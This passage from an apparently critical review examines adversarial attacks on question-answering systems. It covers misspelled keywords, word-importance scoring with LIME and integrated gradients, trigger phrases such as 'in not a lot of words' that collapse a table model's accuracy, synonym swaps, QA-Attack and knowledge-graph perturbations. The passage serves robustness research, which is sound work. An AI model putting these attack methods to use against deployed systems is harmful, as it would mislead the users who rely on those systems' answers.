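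The result for Google Assistant is more surprising, because the assistant had done better than Siri and Alexa in Munster's test and Google had long experience of correcting misspelled searches. The assistant may have handled popular requests well but unusual research questions badly, as Siri apparently did. Or the altered questions may have contained many real-word errors, which are harder for a spelling checker to catch. Separate success rates for non-words and real words would help to decide between these explanations.

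#### Lower-ranked answers

DrQA can also list its k best answers, called the top-k candidates. Xue and colleagues found that the altered questions left fewer correct answers in this list and pushed correct answers further down it.

This hints at where the errors arose. The correct answer cannot appear at any rank if none of the five articles contains it, but it may well appear a few places down if the articles are right and only the reader goes wrong. Fewer correct answers and lower ranks together fit a mixture of both errors, though a list can also lose correct answers when the reader ranks many wrong ones above them.

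Part of the drop in rank could come from the choice of questions. If the team kept only questions that DrQA had answered correctly, as Yuan and colleagues did, the correct answer always started in first place and could only stay there or fall. The altered wording would still have caused any fall, but misspelling some other word might have caused one too. To measure how much the choice of keywords matters, a tester would have to misspell a keyword in one copy of each question and a randomly chosen word in another.

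Rank is at least a better measure here than DrQA's answer scores, which are not probabilities. In three demonstrations from Facebook Research, the scores are about 1,900, 47,000 and 4.5 million. The lowest is for a good definition of question answering, so a tester can't treat a low score as a sign of low confidence.

#### Whether people understood the questions

Xue and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, which the 2019 study lacked. Participants of different genders, ages and mother tongues could understand most of the altered questions. Including people with different mother tongues was a good decision, because someone reading in a second language may find it harder to guess the intended word.

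Based on this result, the abstract says that the altered questions do not affect human understanding, which is a stronger claim than "most". The difference matters for the success rate. If a system fails on 80% of the altered questions and people understand 85% of them, the share that people understand and the system gets wrong could be anywhere from 65% to 80%. It is probably nearer 65%, because a badly garbled word is harder for both people and systems.

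Participants can also understand an altered question without giving it the same answer as the original. Everyone understands "Who invented the periscope?", so it would pass a test of understanding despite being useless as an adversarial question. A stricter evaluation would have participants answer the altered question, or write down what they thought the original was, without having seen the original.

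### Choosing words by grammar or by the system's behaviour

Choosing words by grammar takes a parser a fraction of a second per question and requires no queries to the system before the test itself. The main alternative is to measure how much each word affects the system's answer, for example by deleting words one at a time. That takes at least one extra query per word, or 10,000 for 1,000 ten-word questions, which would be impractical on a phone assistant if someone had to type every query.

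Sentence grammar contains no information about the system being tested, so it can miss the words the system relies on. Chen and colleagues give "Who wrote the film Gigli?" as an example of a WikiMovies question. A parser may well label "film" as the object of "wrote" and attach "Gigli" to "film". The stand-in rule from the telescope example would then misspell "wrote" and "film" but leave "Gigli" alone. "Gigli" is so rare that DrQA's retriever could probably find the right article from that word alone.

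A better rule could always include names, but other words can matter just as much. Another example in the paper is "What U.S. state's motto is 'Live free or Die'?" The grammar points to "motto" and "state" as important words, but the relevant Wikipedia article is called "Live Free or Die", so the retriever could probably find it from the quoted phrase even if both nouns were misspelled.

The reader complicates this further because it learns its own weight for each word of the question during training. Chen and colleagues also took special care over how the network represents words that are frequent in questions, since "what", "how", "which" and "many" could be crucial. A keyword rule that drops every question word would never test their importance. A word can therefore matter a great deal to the retriever and little to the reader in the same system, or the reverse.

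For DrQA, misspelling the rarest word in a question would work better than choosing a word by grammar. A tester could find that word without sending DrQA any queries, by counting how many Wikipedia articles contain each word. This would select both "telescope" and "Gigli". The method would be less suitable for a knowledge-base system, where a common word such as "wrote" may be the only clue to the relation. Using it on Google Assistant would also be guesswork, since outsiders can't see how the system weights words.

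Rarity has become a less reliable guide for research systems too. *Recent Advances in Automated Question Answering In Biomedical Domain* (2021) lists several successors to DrQA, including DPR, RAG and FiD, that replaced TF-IDF with retrieval by learned vectors. It also lists GAR, which kept a word-matching retriever but first had a language model add words to the query. Those extra words might make up for a misspelled one if the language model recognised it.

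Parsers also make mistakes. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models* that small changes to a text can cause a parser to analyse it wrongly. DPAEG extracts the keywords before it misspells them, so its own misspellings can't cause this problem. But the original questions may already contain errors, and a parser may pick out the wrong keywords from one like "What did ryan dunn died from?"

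A correct answer to a DPAEG question is therefore hard to interpret. The system may be robust to misspelled keywords, or DPAEG may have misspelled a word the system didn't need. The question's grammar doesn't show which happened, so a low attack success rate would be weak evidence of robustness. A high rate is easier to interpret, provided people would still answer the altered questions the same way.

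## Measuring which words a model relies on, then changing them

A word-importance score measures how much a word affects a system's answer, which can't be determined from the question's grammar. Researchers compute the score using several methods, which require different levels of access to the model and can score the same word differently.

### Removing one word at a time

The simplest way is to delete a word and measure how much less confident the model becomes in its original answer. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, give a formula for the words of a passage. Applied to a question, it is:

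Iᵢ = log P(a | q) − log P(a | q without word i)

Here a is the model's answer to the full question q, and P(a | q) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to "What is the density of gold?" a probability of 80%. If deleting "density" lowers this to 5%, the word's score is ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.8. If deleting "the" lowers it to 78%, the score is 0.03. (These probabilities are made up.)

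The tester needs the model's probabilities but doesn't need to see inside the model. A tester who sees only the answers, as on a phone assistant, could find which words change the answer when deleted but couldn't rank those words by importance.

The method works badly when two words carry the same information. In "Which author wrote Hamlet?", either "author" or "wrote" is enough to show what the user wants, so each may score close to 0 when deleted alone, even though deleting both leaves only "Which Hamlet?"

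Models can also behave strangely on questions with missing words. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes an experiment that kept deleting the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same. SQuAD questions often shrank to a single word, and the model was sometimes more confident than before, although no person could have answered with confidence. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) similarly object that a model's score on an edited image may drop simply because its training data contained nothing like that image. Part of a removal score may likewise come from the broken grammar rather than the missing word.

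### Removing words at random: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A tester makes many copies of the question with random words removed, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model predicts the output by adding up a fixed weight for each word still in the question, and those weights are the importance scores. The best weights minimise

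Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ − … − wₙzₙ)²

where the sum runs over all the copies. For each copy z, zᵢ is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if not, f(z) is the model's probability for the original answer, and wᵢ is the weight of word i. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less influence to copies that differ more from the original. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the influence shrinks. The method also limits how many words can have a weight, so that a person can read the result.

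Suppose a model answers the Hamlet question correctly as long as "author" or "wrote" is present. If a tester tries all four combinations of keeping or removing these two words, leaves the other words in place and counts every copy of the question equally, each of the two words gets a weight of 0.5, whereas removing one word at a time gave 0.

LIME treats the model as a black box, and f(z) can be 1 if the answer stayed the same and 0 if it changed, so in principle LIME would work on a phone assistant. The obstacle is the number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one of their timing examples. A ten-word question has only 1,024 combinations of kept and removed words, but trying them all would still take over 90 times as many queries as removing one word at a time.

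*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that choosing the copies at random also makes the scores uncertain. Two runs may therefore pick different keywords. With a short question, a tester can avoid this by using every combination.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measures how much a model relies on each word by using the model's internal calculations instead of deleting words. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as one of those numbers changes slightly.

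The gradient at the question itself can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, as if x had no effect, yet the output would be 0 without x. Their solution is to add up the gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input to the real one:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

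- F is the model's probability for a particular answer.
- x is the question as a list of numbers, and xᵢ is one of those numbers.
- x′ is the baseline, an input without information, such as an empty question.
- α runs from 0 to 1 and moves the input from the baseline to the question.
- ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to xᵢ at each point on the way.

A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers that represent it. In the example above, x = 2 and x′ = 0. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

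The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 for the full question and 0.1 for an empty one, the scores add up to 0.8. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 points on the path, and the tester uses completeness to check that the approximation is close enough.

| Method | What the tester needs | Model runs for a ten-word question |
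|---|---|---|
| Removal | Probability of the original answer | 11 |
| LIME | Probability of the original answer, or the answers alone | Up to 1,024 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients, which normally require the model's weights | About 20 to 300 |

The methods can give different results even for a simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1. An older method from economics divides the credit equally, and they concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Removing either input reduces the output to 0, so a method based on removal would give both full credit. Which word counts as most important therefore depends partly on the method, and the best check is to change the word and see how the output changes.

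### Trigger words in questions about tables

Mudrakarta and colleagues made that check in 2018 with a model called Neural Programmer. It answers questions from WikiTableQuestions, a collection of 22,033 questions about 2,108 tables from Wikipedia. The model turns each question into a short program of four operations on the table's rows and columns, such as finding the lowest value in the score column and printing the name next to it. It answered 33.5% of the validation questions correctly.

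Researchers used integrated gradients to find which words led a model to choose each operation in the programs it wrote to answer questions about tables. For the question "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", the model's program dropped the last row of the table and picked the first remaining row. This gave the right answer only because the table listed nations in order of gold medals and the winner was not in the last row.

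For the operation "first", the word "gold" scored 0.98, "most" scored −0.62, and a separate signal marking the columns that match the question scored 1.96. "Most" should have led the model to look for a maximum, and it did lower the score for "first", but "gold" and the column signal outweighed it. All the scores for "first", including those of the other words, add up to 0.99. By completeness, the probability of choosing "first" must have risen from almost 0 with an empty question to almost 1 with the real one.

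Across the questions, words with little content, such as "in", "at" and "the", influenced the choice of operations more than nouns and adjectives did. The model still reached more than half its usual accuracy with the column signal and a vocabulary of only five items ("many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for matches between question and table). When it was given no question, about 37% of its operations were the same as with the real question.

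Mudrakarta and colleagues then built three attacks on these weaknesses.

They wrote phrases that don't change a question's meaning but contain words that trigger the wrong operations. For example, they added "in not a lot of words" to "which nation earned the most gold medals?" This doesn't change the answer, but "not" is a trigger for the operations "next", "last" and "min". For comparison, they also added phrases made of words with low scores.

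| Added phrase | Accuracy with the phrase after the question | Accuracy with the phrase before the question |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| in not many words | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| if its all the same | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| one way or another | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| do you know (comparison) | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| please answer (comparison) | 30.7% | 32.3% |

The study's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, combines the four attack phrases. It counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each phrase. No single phrase lowered accuracy as much, although the most effective one still made the model fail on at least 70% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

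Combining several attempts always lowers the score, so the comparison phrases are needed as a baseline. The two comparison phrases together left a score of 27.1%, while "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same" together left 5.6%. Both pairs had the same number of attempts, so most of the drop came from the trigger words rather than the extra text.

One test deleted stop words, which are common words that people often leave out of searches. For "What ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and the model gave a wrong answer once "at" was deleted. Deleting stop words from the questions that the model had answered correctly lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. The published list of deleted words doesn't include "at", but it does include "only", which can change what a question means ("Which player scored only one goal?"), so a few of these failures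 may be the fault of the test.

The row-reordering attack changes the order of the table's rows without changing the question. For example, if the question asks which nation won the most gold medals and that nation is no longer in the first row, a program that picks the first row gives the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 23% under this attack.

The system for questions about photographs had similar faults. Three generic opening phrases together lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, while three comparison phrases lowered it to 46.9%. The system was also over-stable. When the researchers replaced a question's subject with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood", it gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

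This is strong evidence that the scores identified words the models relied on. It also shows a limit of choosing keywords by grammar, since a rule that selects verbs, objects and names would be very unlikely to include "at". Finding the triggers required access to the models' gradients, but anyone can reuse them by typing them into a question. Two of them, "in not a lot of words" and "in not many words", worsened the performance of both the table model and the photograph model. The study doesn't test them on other models, so it's unclear how well they transfer.

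### Synonyms, near neighbours and random words

In *Are you tough enough?*, Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018) tested DrQA (whose reader the previous section described), BiDAF and QANet on SQuAD questions. For each question, they chose the word with the highest LIME score as the keyword and replaced it in three ways.

In "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?", the keyword was "people". The synonym version replaced it with "citizens". Software suggested the synonyms, and human annotators checked and corrected them. Another version used the word whose embedding was closest to the keyword's, here "those". The last version used a random word, which in the printed example is "random".

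Embeddings reflect how words are used, so words with similar embeddings needn't have similar meanings. "Up" and "down" are nearest neighbours in GloVe, the set of embeddings the team used, and "victory" is close to "defeat". A model that treats neighbours as equivalent could therefore miss a reversal of meaning.

The test used 500 questions for each condition and only those that the model had answered correctly before the change. The accuracies after each replacement were:

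| Model | Near neighbour | Synonym | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| BiDAF | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| QANet | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Replacing one word with a checked synonym made the models fail on 30% to 36% of the questions they had answered correctly. That is a high failure rate for such a mild change. However, the study never replaces words that have low LIME scores, so it can't show how much the choice of word contributed to the failures.

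#### Do the models prefer neighbours to synonyms?

All three models did better with near neighbours than with true synonyms. Rychalska and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on the numbers in the embeddings rather than the meaning of the words, but the table supports this less well than they suggest.

A high score on the neighbour questions is a fault only if the neighbour changes the meaning. By the paper's own count, 37% of the neighbour replacements were antonyms or other serious changes of meaning. In the other 63%, the old answer may well still have been correct. "How many those lived in Warsaw" is bad English, but most readers would still give the population. "Citizens", however, is not quite a synonym of "people", since a city can have residents who are not citizens.

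The differences are also small. With 500 questions in each set, DrQA's gap between 0.69 and 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03 if the two sets are independent. The gap is 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. BiDAF's gap is about the same, and QANet's is only 0.7 standard errors. Averaging the three models gives a gap of 2.4 standard errors, but that assumes their errors are unrelated, which is unlikely for similar models tested on the same collection.

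If both sets contain versions of the same original questions, comparing them question by question would be a more sensitive test. DrQA's gap would then pass the threshold if fewer than about 155 of the 500 questions had different outcomes in the two versions. The published totals are not enough to work out how many did.

Another figure in the study better supports the team's worry. DrQA changed its answer to only 37% of the neighbour questions whose meaning had changed (by coincidence, the same percentage as before). It therefore kept the old answer about 63% of the time when the meaning had changed, compared with 64% when a true synonym had left the meaning intact. On this evidence, DrQA hardly distinguished between the two kinds of change.

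However, a model trained on SQuAD always has to pick some stretch of the passage as its answer. If the passage doesn't answer the altered question, repeating the old answer may be no worse than picking another.

#### Retraining

Rychalska and colleagues retrained DrQA in two ways. The first added two or three extra copies of every training question, each missing one random word, so that the model would depend less on any single word. With three copies, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.70 on synonyms and from 0.69 to 0.77 on near neighbours. The second let training adjust the embeddings of the 10,000 or 30,000 most common words, which also improved both scores. The largest gain on synonyms from any version was about 7 percentage points, with no noticeable loss on ordinary questions.

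Training with missing words had a drawback, however. On the questions whose meaning had changed, the share of changed answers fell from 37% to 34% with two copies and 30% with three. The model became less over-sensitive but apparently more over-stable, as one would expect after training it to give the same answer whichever word is missing. The evidence for this drawback is thin, since the fall from 37% to 30% amounts to about 35 of 500 questions. Adjusting the embeddings left the share almost unchanged, at 38% and 36%.

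### Combining attention and removal scores: QA-Attack

The removal formula given earlier comes from QA-Attack, which Li and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in September 2025. QA-Attack changes words in the passage, not the question, so it doesn't produce adversarial questions, but its way of choosing words would also work on questions.

QA-Attack gives every word of the passage a removal score and a second score based on attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each word draws on each of the others. The program puts the two scores on the same scale, adds them, and picks the five words with the highest totals. It then uses BERT to generate two replacements for each word and keeps the version that moves the model furthest from its original answer.

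Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that attention is an incomplete measure of a word's influence, because words can also affect the output by other routes. In tests by Li and colleagues, combining the attention and removal scores worked better than using either alone, and attention contributed more than removal. The attention scores come from a version of T5, a language model, that other researchers had trained to answer questions. That version was also one of the models under attack, so in that case the attack used the target's own attention. BERT was also vulnerable, which suggests that attention scores from one model can help attack another.

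On SQuAD, the attack reportedly cut T5's F1 from 88.9 to 4.67 and BERT's from 88.5 to 6.42. But the reported exact-match scores after the attack are higher than these F1 scores, at 5.68 for T5 and 13.31 for BERT. That should be impossible if both measures cover the same answers, because every exact match has an F1 of 1. Either some of the figures are wrong or the two measures cover different answers.

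The altered passages may also have changed in meaning. In an example from the preprint by Li and colleagues, the question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?" The attack changed "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy" in the passage, and the model then answered "William I of Normandy", which is a reasonable reading of the altered text. In the journal version, Li and colleagues write that they did not focus on whether people would notice the changes, and they rely on automatic measures of similarity instead.

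Adapting QA-Attack to questions would require changing its settings, because five altered words are a small part of a passage but half of a ten-word question.

### Changes written by people: RobuT

Annotators can preserve a question's meaning more reliably than a program that swaps words. *ROBUT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used annotators to build a large test for systems that answer questions about tables. It contains 143,477 pairs of original and altered examples based on three collections, including WikiTableQuestions. Most of the alterations are to the table, such as renaming or shuffling columns, but two kinds are to the question. In one, annotators changed key entities, for example by replacing them with synonyms, and in the other they changed the sentence structure.

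The annotators saw the answers of a model called TaBERT as they wrote, and had to look for changes that could make it answer differently. The model's behaviour guided their choice of words, so the aim was similar to that of computing importance scores, though they didn't compute any. Two evaluators rated the quality of a sample of 100 word-level changes, and 96% of the changes averaged at least 4 out of 5. This was a better check than the earlier studies in this section made.

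On questions from WikiTableQuestions, changing key words had the following effect:

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 45.6% | 38.6% | 22.2% |
| TableFormer | 49.5% | 42.7% | 21.5% |
| TAPEX | 54.7% | 49.2% | 15.7% |
| OmniTab | 58.0% | 54.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-3 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 6.3% |

The falls in accuracy understate the success rates because some changes also turned wrong answers into right ones. TAPAS lost about 10 percentage points of correct answers and gained about 3.

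These models did far better than Neural Programmer had against the added phrases, but the two tests were very different. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote phrases against the model they were testing and combined several attempts, while Zhao and colleagues made one change per example and wrote it against a different model.

They conclude that large language models are more robust, and GPT-3's rate of 6.3% is the lowest. But to limit costs, they tested GPT-3 on only 200 examples for each kind of change. It answered about 82 of the original questions correctly, so the 6.3% is based on about 5 failures. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%, which is clearly better than TAPAS's rate but not clearly better than OmniTab's.

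GPT-3 also ran with a setting that makes its answers partly random, so some of the five may have been unrelated to the changed words. But the annotators had aimed their changes at TaBERT, which probably made the test harder for models of a similar design, such as TAPAS, than for GPT-3. OmniTab still answered 54.1% of the altered questions correctly, compared with 40.3% for GPT-3.

Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3 write altered questions for training. Training on these questions raised TAPAS's accuracy on questions with changed key words from 38.6% to 43.1% and TAPEX's from 49.2% to 52.4%, but accuracy on unaltered questions fell by about 2 points for both models. The generated questions cost about $1.50 per hundred, compared with $80 for questions written by people, but some were flawed. For example, GPT-3 changed "How many districts were created in the 1900's?" to ask about the nineteenth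 century instead of the twentieth.

### Questions about tables in 2026

Much of the later work on tables changes the table and leaves the question as it is. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026), for example, describes RobuT only as a test that alters rows and columns. Such tests are still relevant to keywords because a system has to match words in the question to the table's headings, and renaming a column can break that match just as replacing a word in the question can.

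In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) include renamed columns among twelve kinds of change that should not affect the answer. They tested eight recent language models, which could write and run code to analyse the tables. The most robust, Claude-Sonnet-5, failed on 9.10% of the altered tasks whose originals it had solved. Some of these failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

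The same study tests something close to over-stability. Shi and colleagues made seven other kinds of change that removed or contradicted information needed for the answer, so a good system should decline to answer or ask for clarification. They gave 1 point for a full refusal and half a point for a reply that noticed the problem but answered anyway. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 24.21% of the possible points. These models were much better at finding an answer in a rearranged table than at noticing when a table no longer contained one.

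*GLARE* (2026) tests how changing questions affects a system that uses a small language model, Gemma 2 9B, to turn them into SQL, a language for querying databases. Dropping words reduced accuracy the most. On questions such as "percent bedroom bed", the model's accuracy was 42.6%, barely above the 39.9% of a simple program that looks for fixed text patterns. *GLARE* attributes much of the drop to the loss of content words that the system needs to write a correct query. A person might not be able to answer such questions either, so many of these failures are not evidence of poor robustness.

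## Changed entity and relation words in knowledge-graph question answering

A system that answers from a knowledge graph depends on the names and relation words in a question. In an August 2026 study, Kumar and Mishra changed both, along with word order and grammar. They mainly tested GNN-RAG, the four-stage system described earlier. In their main result, rearranging questions cut GNN-RAG's accuracy from 52.9% to 0.68%, but their own figures suggest that most of this drop had little to do with the wording.

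They took their questions from two collections based on Freebase, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). Yuan and colleagues had used WebQSP on Siri and Zo. Its 1,639 test questions each require one or two links of the graph, while CWQ's 3,531 test questions require two to four. According to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), CWQ's makers added conditions to the formal queries of WebQSP, then used templates and crowd workers to turn them into questions.

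### One question through the pipeline

The answer to "In which town was the director of Alien born?" is South Shields, which is two links away from the film: (Alien, director, Ridley Scott) and (Ridley Scott, place of birth, South Shields).

GNN-RAG's entity linker, ELQ, matches "Alien" to the entry for the 1979 film, which becomes the seed. The neural network can't search all of Freebase because it is too large, so the system gathers a subgraph around the seed. It uses breadth-first search, which adds every entry linked to the seed in the first round and every entry linked to those in the second. Two rounds reach South Shields, but they can also add thousands of irrelevant entries.

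GNN-RAG uses personalised PageRank instead. It imagines a walker who starts at the seed and at each step either follows a random link or jumps back to the seed. The share of time that the walker spends at each entry satisfies

p = cs + (1 − c)Mp

where p lists the shares, s is 1 for the seed and 0 for everything else, c is the chance of jumping back, and M divides each entry's share equally among its links. The system keeps the entries with the highest shares. Suppose c is 0.2, Alien has 10 links and Ridley Scott has 20. The chance of walking straight from Alien to South Shields is then (0.8/10) × (0.8/20), or 0.0032. (These numbers are made up and ignore other routes.)

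The graph neural network then passes information outwards from the seed, giving more weight to links that match the question's relation words, here "director" and "born". South Shields should get the highest score, and a language model, Llama-2-7B, then writes the reply.

Suppose someone types "Alein" and the linker picks Aliens, the 1986 sequel. Two rounds of breadth-first search reach its director, James Cameron, and his birthplace, Kapuskasing. They also reach Alien and Ridley Scott through the link between the two films, but South Shields is three links away, so it is left out of the subgraph and no later stage can choose it. With PageRank, the direct route from Aliens to South Shields has a probability of only 0.00026 if Aliens also has 10 links, so the town is much more likely to be left out. Even if the subgraph included it, following "director" and "born" from the wrong film would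 lead to Kapuskasing.

### How a language model wrote the altered questions

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the altered questions. Its instructions included the original question, the correct answer and a description of the change to make. The examples below apply those descriptions to the Alien question.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | In which town was the director of Jaws born? |
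| Restructuring | The director of Alien was born in which town? |
| Relation synonym | In which town was the film-maker behind Alien born? |
| Relation paraphrase | What is the birthplace of the person who directed the film Alien? |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | Alien was directed by a person born in which town? |
| Inserted name | In which town was the director of Alien, not Jaws, born? |
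| Mixed noise | What town was the director of Alien born in? |

None of these is a misspelling. The entity swap changes the answer, so it isn't an adversarial question, and Kumar and Mishra use it only to examine the linker. Restructuring can also mean adding a true but unnecessary condition or replacing an intermediate entity with another of its names. The instructions forbade changes that would allow more answers, such as replacing "won" with "shortlisted for".

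Two automatic filters then checked each restructured question and relation synonym. One required a perplexity below 50 according to GPT-2-large, an older language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Filtering by perplexity removes clumsy English but doesn't test meaning.

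The other filter required a BERTScore above 0.85. BERTScore represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. In a long question, changing one word may barely lower the score even if it changes the answer.

The last check was therefore the most important. It required the altered question to produce the same answer from Freebase as the original. This requires a formal query for the new wording, and Kumar and Mishra don't explain how they obtained one. They report that 92.4% of the altered questions passed the two filters and 94.1% passed the answer check. They also inspected 500 random questions of each type except the entity swap and judged them natural and faithful, but they don't give an error rate.

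### The reported collapse

Kumar and Mishra ran the altered questions in two ways. In the full pipeline, the system built a new subgraph for each one. In the other set-up, the neural network received the subgraph built for the original question and only the wording changed. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Change | CWQ, full pipeline | WebQSP, full pipeline | CWQ, original subgraph | WebQSP, original subgraph |
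|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 74.3 | 57.4 | 74.3 |
| Entity swap | 0.31 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Restructuring | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.5 | 68.2 |
| Relation synonym | 20.31 | 50.95 | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Relation paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Active/passive | 0.51 | 0.37 | 57.2 | 72.9 |
| Inserted name | 0.40 | 0.43 | 56.5 | 70.5 |
| Mixed noise | 0.57 | 0.49 | – | – |

(The last two columns use a slightly different measure, so each column should be compared only with its own first row.)

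Kumar and Mishra conclude that the neural network handles new wording well and that the failure occurs in building the subgraph. They report that 74% of the subgraphs for restructured CWQ questions contained the correct answer, but that the path to it was usually missing. They attribute this to PageRank having gathered the entries needed for the original order of steps rather than the new one.

This explanation is hard to accept. The form of PageRank described for this run depends only on the seeds and the graph, not on word order. The linker chose the same top seed for 97.5% of the restructured questions, and the new subgraphs overlapped with the originals by 88.5%. When given the original subgraphs, the neural network answered the restructured CWQ questions about as accurately as the unaltered ones. Subgraphs this similar should not reduce its accuracy to almost nothing.

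The system apparently failed on these subgraphs even when the question was unchanged. When an altered question failed the filters, Kumar and Mishra used the original instead. These originals made up 13.4% of the restructured CWQ set, or about 473 questions. At its usual accuracy of 52.9%, the system should have answered about 250 of them correctly, but it answered only 24 questions correctly in the whole set. On WebQSP, it should have answered about 113 of some 152 unaltered questions correctly, but it got only 8 right in the whole set. The rejected questions may have been harder than average, but hardly by enough to explain these gaps.

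The baseline has a related problem, because the unaltered questions ran with seeds from the answer key, while the altered ones ran with seeds that ELQ found. ELQ found at least one correct entity in only 68.3% of the original WebQSP questions, less than the 74.3% that the system supposedly answered correctly. Kumar and Mishra themselves attribute the lower score on relation synonyms to this difference in seeds rather than to the synonyms.

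Another table in the study reports a run that also combines ELQ's seeds with ordinary PageRank, but its accuracy on restructured CWQ questions is 15.38%, not 0.68%. To find out how much the wording matters, the researchers would have to run the original questions with ELQ's seeds too and compare the results.

The printed examples raise the same doubt. In one, "What countries in the Chamorro Time Zone are in Oceania?" became "What countries within the Chamorro Time Zone are located in Oceania?" and the subgraph shrank from 6,412 triples to 89. Adding "within" and "located" seems unlikely to have caused that drop by itself, and the two subgraphs came from different methods.

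#### A test with a proper baseline

Kumar and Mishra repeated the experiment on MetaQA, a set of questions about films with its own knowledge base of 43,234 entities and 9 relations. This time they ran the original and altered questions through the same pipeline, which gathers a neighbourhood around the seed without PageRank. With an automatic linker, accuracy on the 14,872 original two-step questions was 79.3%. Restructuring the questions lowered it by 0.3 percentage points, relation synonyms by 2.1 and relation paraphrases by 12.1.

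They take the absence of a collapse as confirmation that PageRank is to blame, but the fairer baseline could equally explain it. MetaQA also covers one subject with very few relations, so these modest losses may not carry over to Freebase.

### Entity swaps that have no answer

Swapping the entity lowered the share of questions in which ELQ found a correct entity from 57.4% to 23.1% on CWQ and from 68.3% to 14.1% on WebQSP. Accuracy fell to almost zero. But 45.6% of the swapped CWQ questions have no answer, because Freebase contains no path from the new entity that fits the rest of the question. If the new film's entry doesn't name a director, for instance, no system can find the director's birthplace in the graph. Such questions shouldn't count as failures of the linker.

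To separate the two problems, Kumar and Mishra gave the system the correct new entity and gathered the subgraph by breadth-first search. This set-up, GraftNet-BFS, answered 8.2% of all the swapped CWQ questions and 14.1% of the 1,920 that had an answer. With ELQ, the system answered 0.31% in both cases.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the unanswerable questions contributed no correct answers, a score of 8.2% on the full set would mean 15.1% on the answerable questions. The reported 14.1% implies that about 19 correct answers were counted for supposedly unanswerable questions. For WebQSP, the study describes every swapped question as answerable but reports different scores for all questions (44.6%) and answerable ones (51.4%).

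The errors are too small to change the main comparison on CWQ. Unanswerable questions roughly halve the GraftNet-BFS score, but they can't explain ELQ's near-zero score, which is just as low on answerable questions. The fall in linking is also real evidence, because a linker can find the named entity whether or not the question has an answer. The gain from 0.31% to 14.1% is less informative, because GraftNet-BFS changed both the seed and how the subgraph was gathered, and the ELQ subgraphs produced almost no correct answers even when the names were intact. With the right entity supplied, the system still failed on about 86% of the answerable questions, so linking was not the only problem.

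### Damage to names and to relation words

The fairest comparisons come from MetaQA and from GMT-KBQA, which translates the question directly into a formal query instead of searching a subgraph. On unaltered questions, GMT-KBQA's accuracy was 36.9% on CWQ and 35.5% on WebQSP. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each change.

| Test | Name replaced | Name inserted | Relation synonym | Relation paraphrase |
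|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMT-KBQA, CWQ | 18.6 | 18.4 | 4.6 | – |
| GMT-KBQA, WebQSP | 24.7 | 26.1 | 3.5 | – |
| GNN-RAG, MetaQA two-step, automatic linker | – | 8.3 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| GNN-RAG, MetaQA two-step, correct seeds | – | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10.8 |

Changes to names reduce GMT-KBQA's performance at least four times as much as relation synonyms do. The "name replaced" column needs some caution because Kumar and Mishra label this change an alias, meaning another name for the same thing, but elsewhere they use that label for swaps that change the answer. The results for inserted names are better evidence because those questions still contain the right name.

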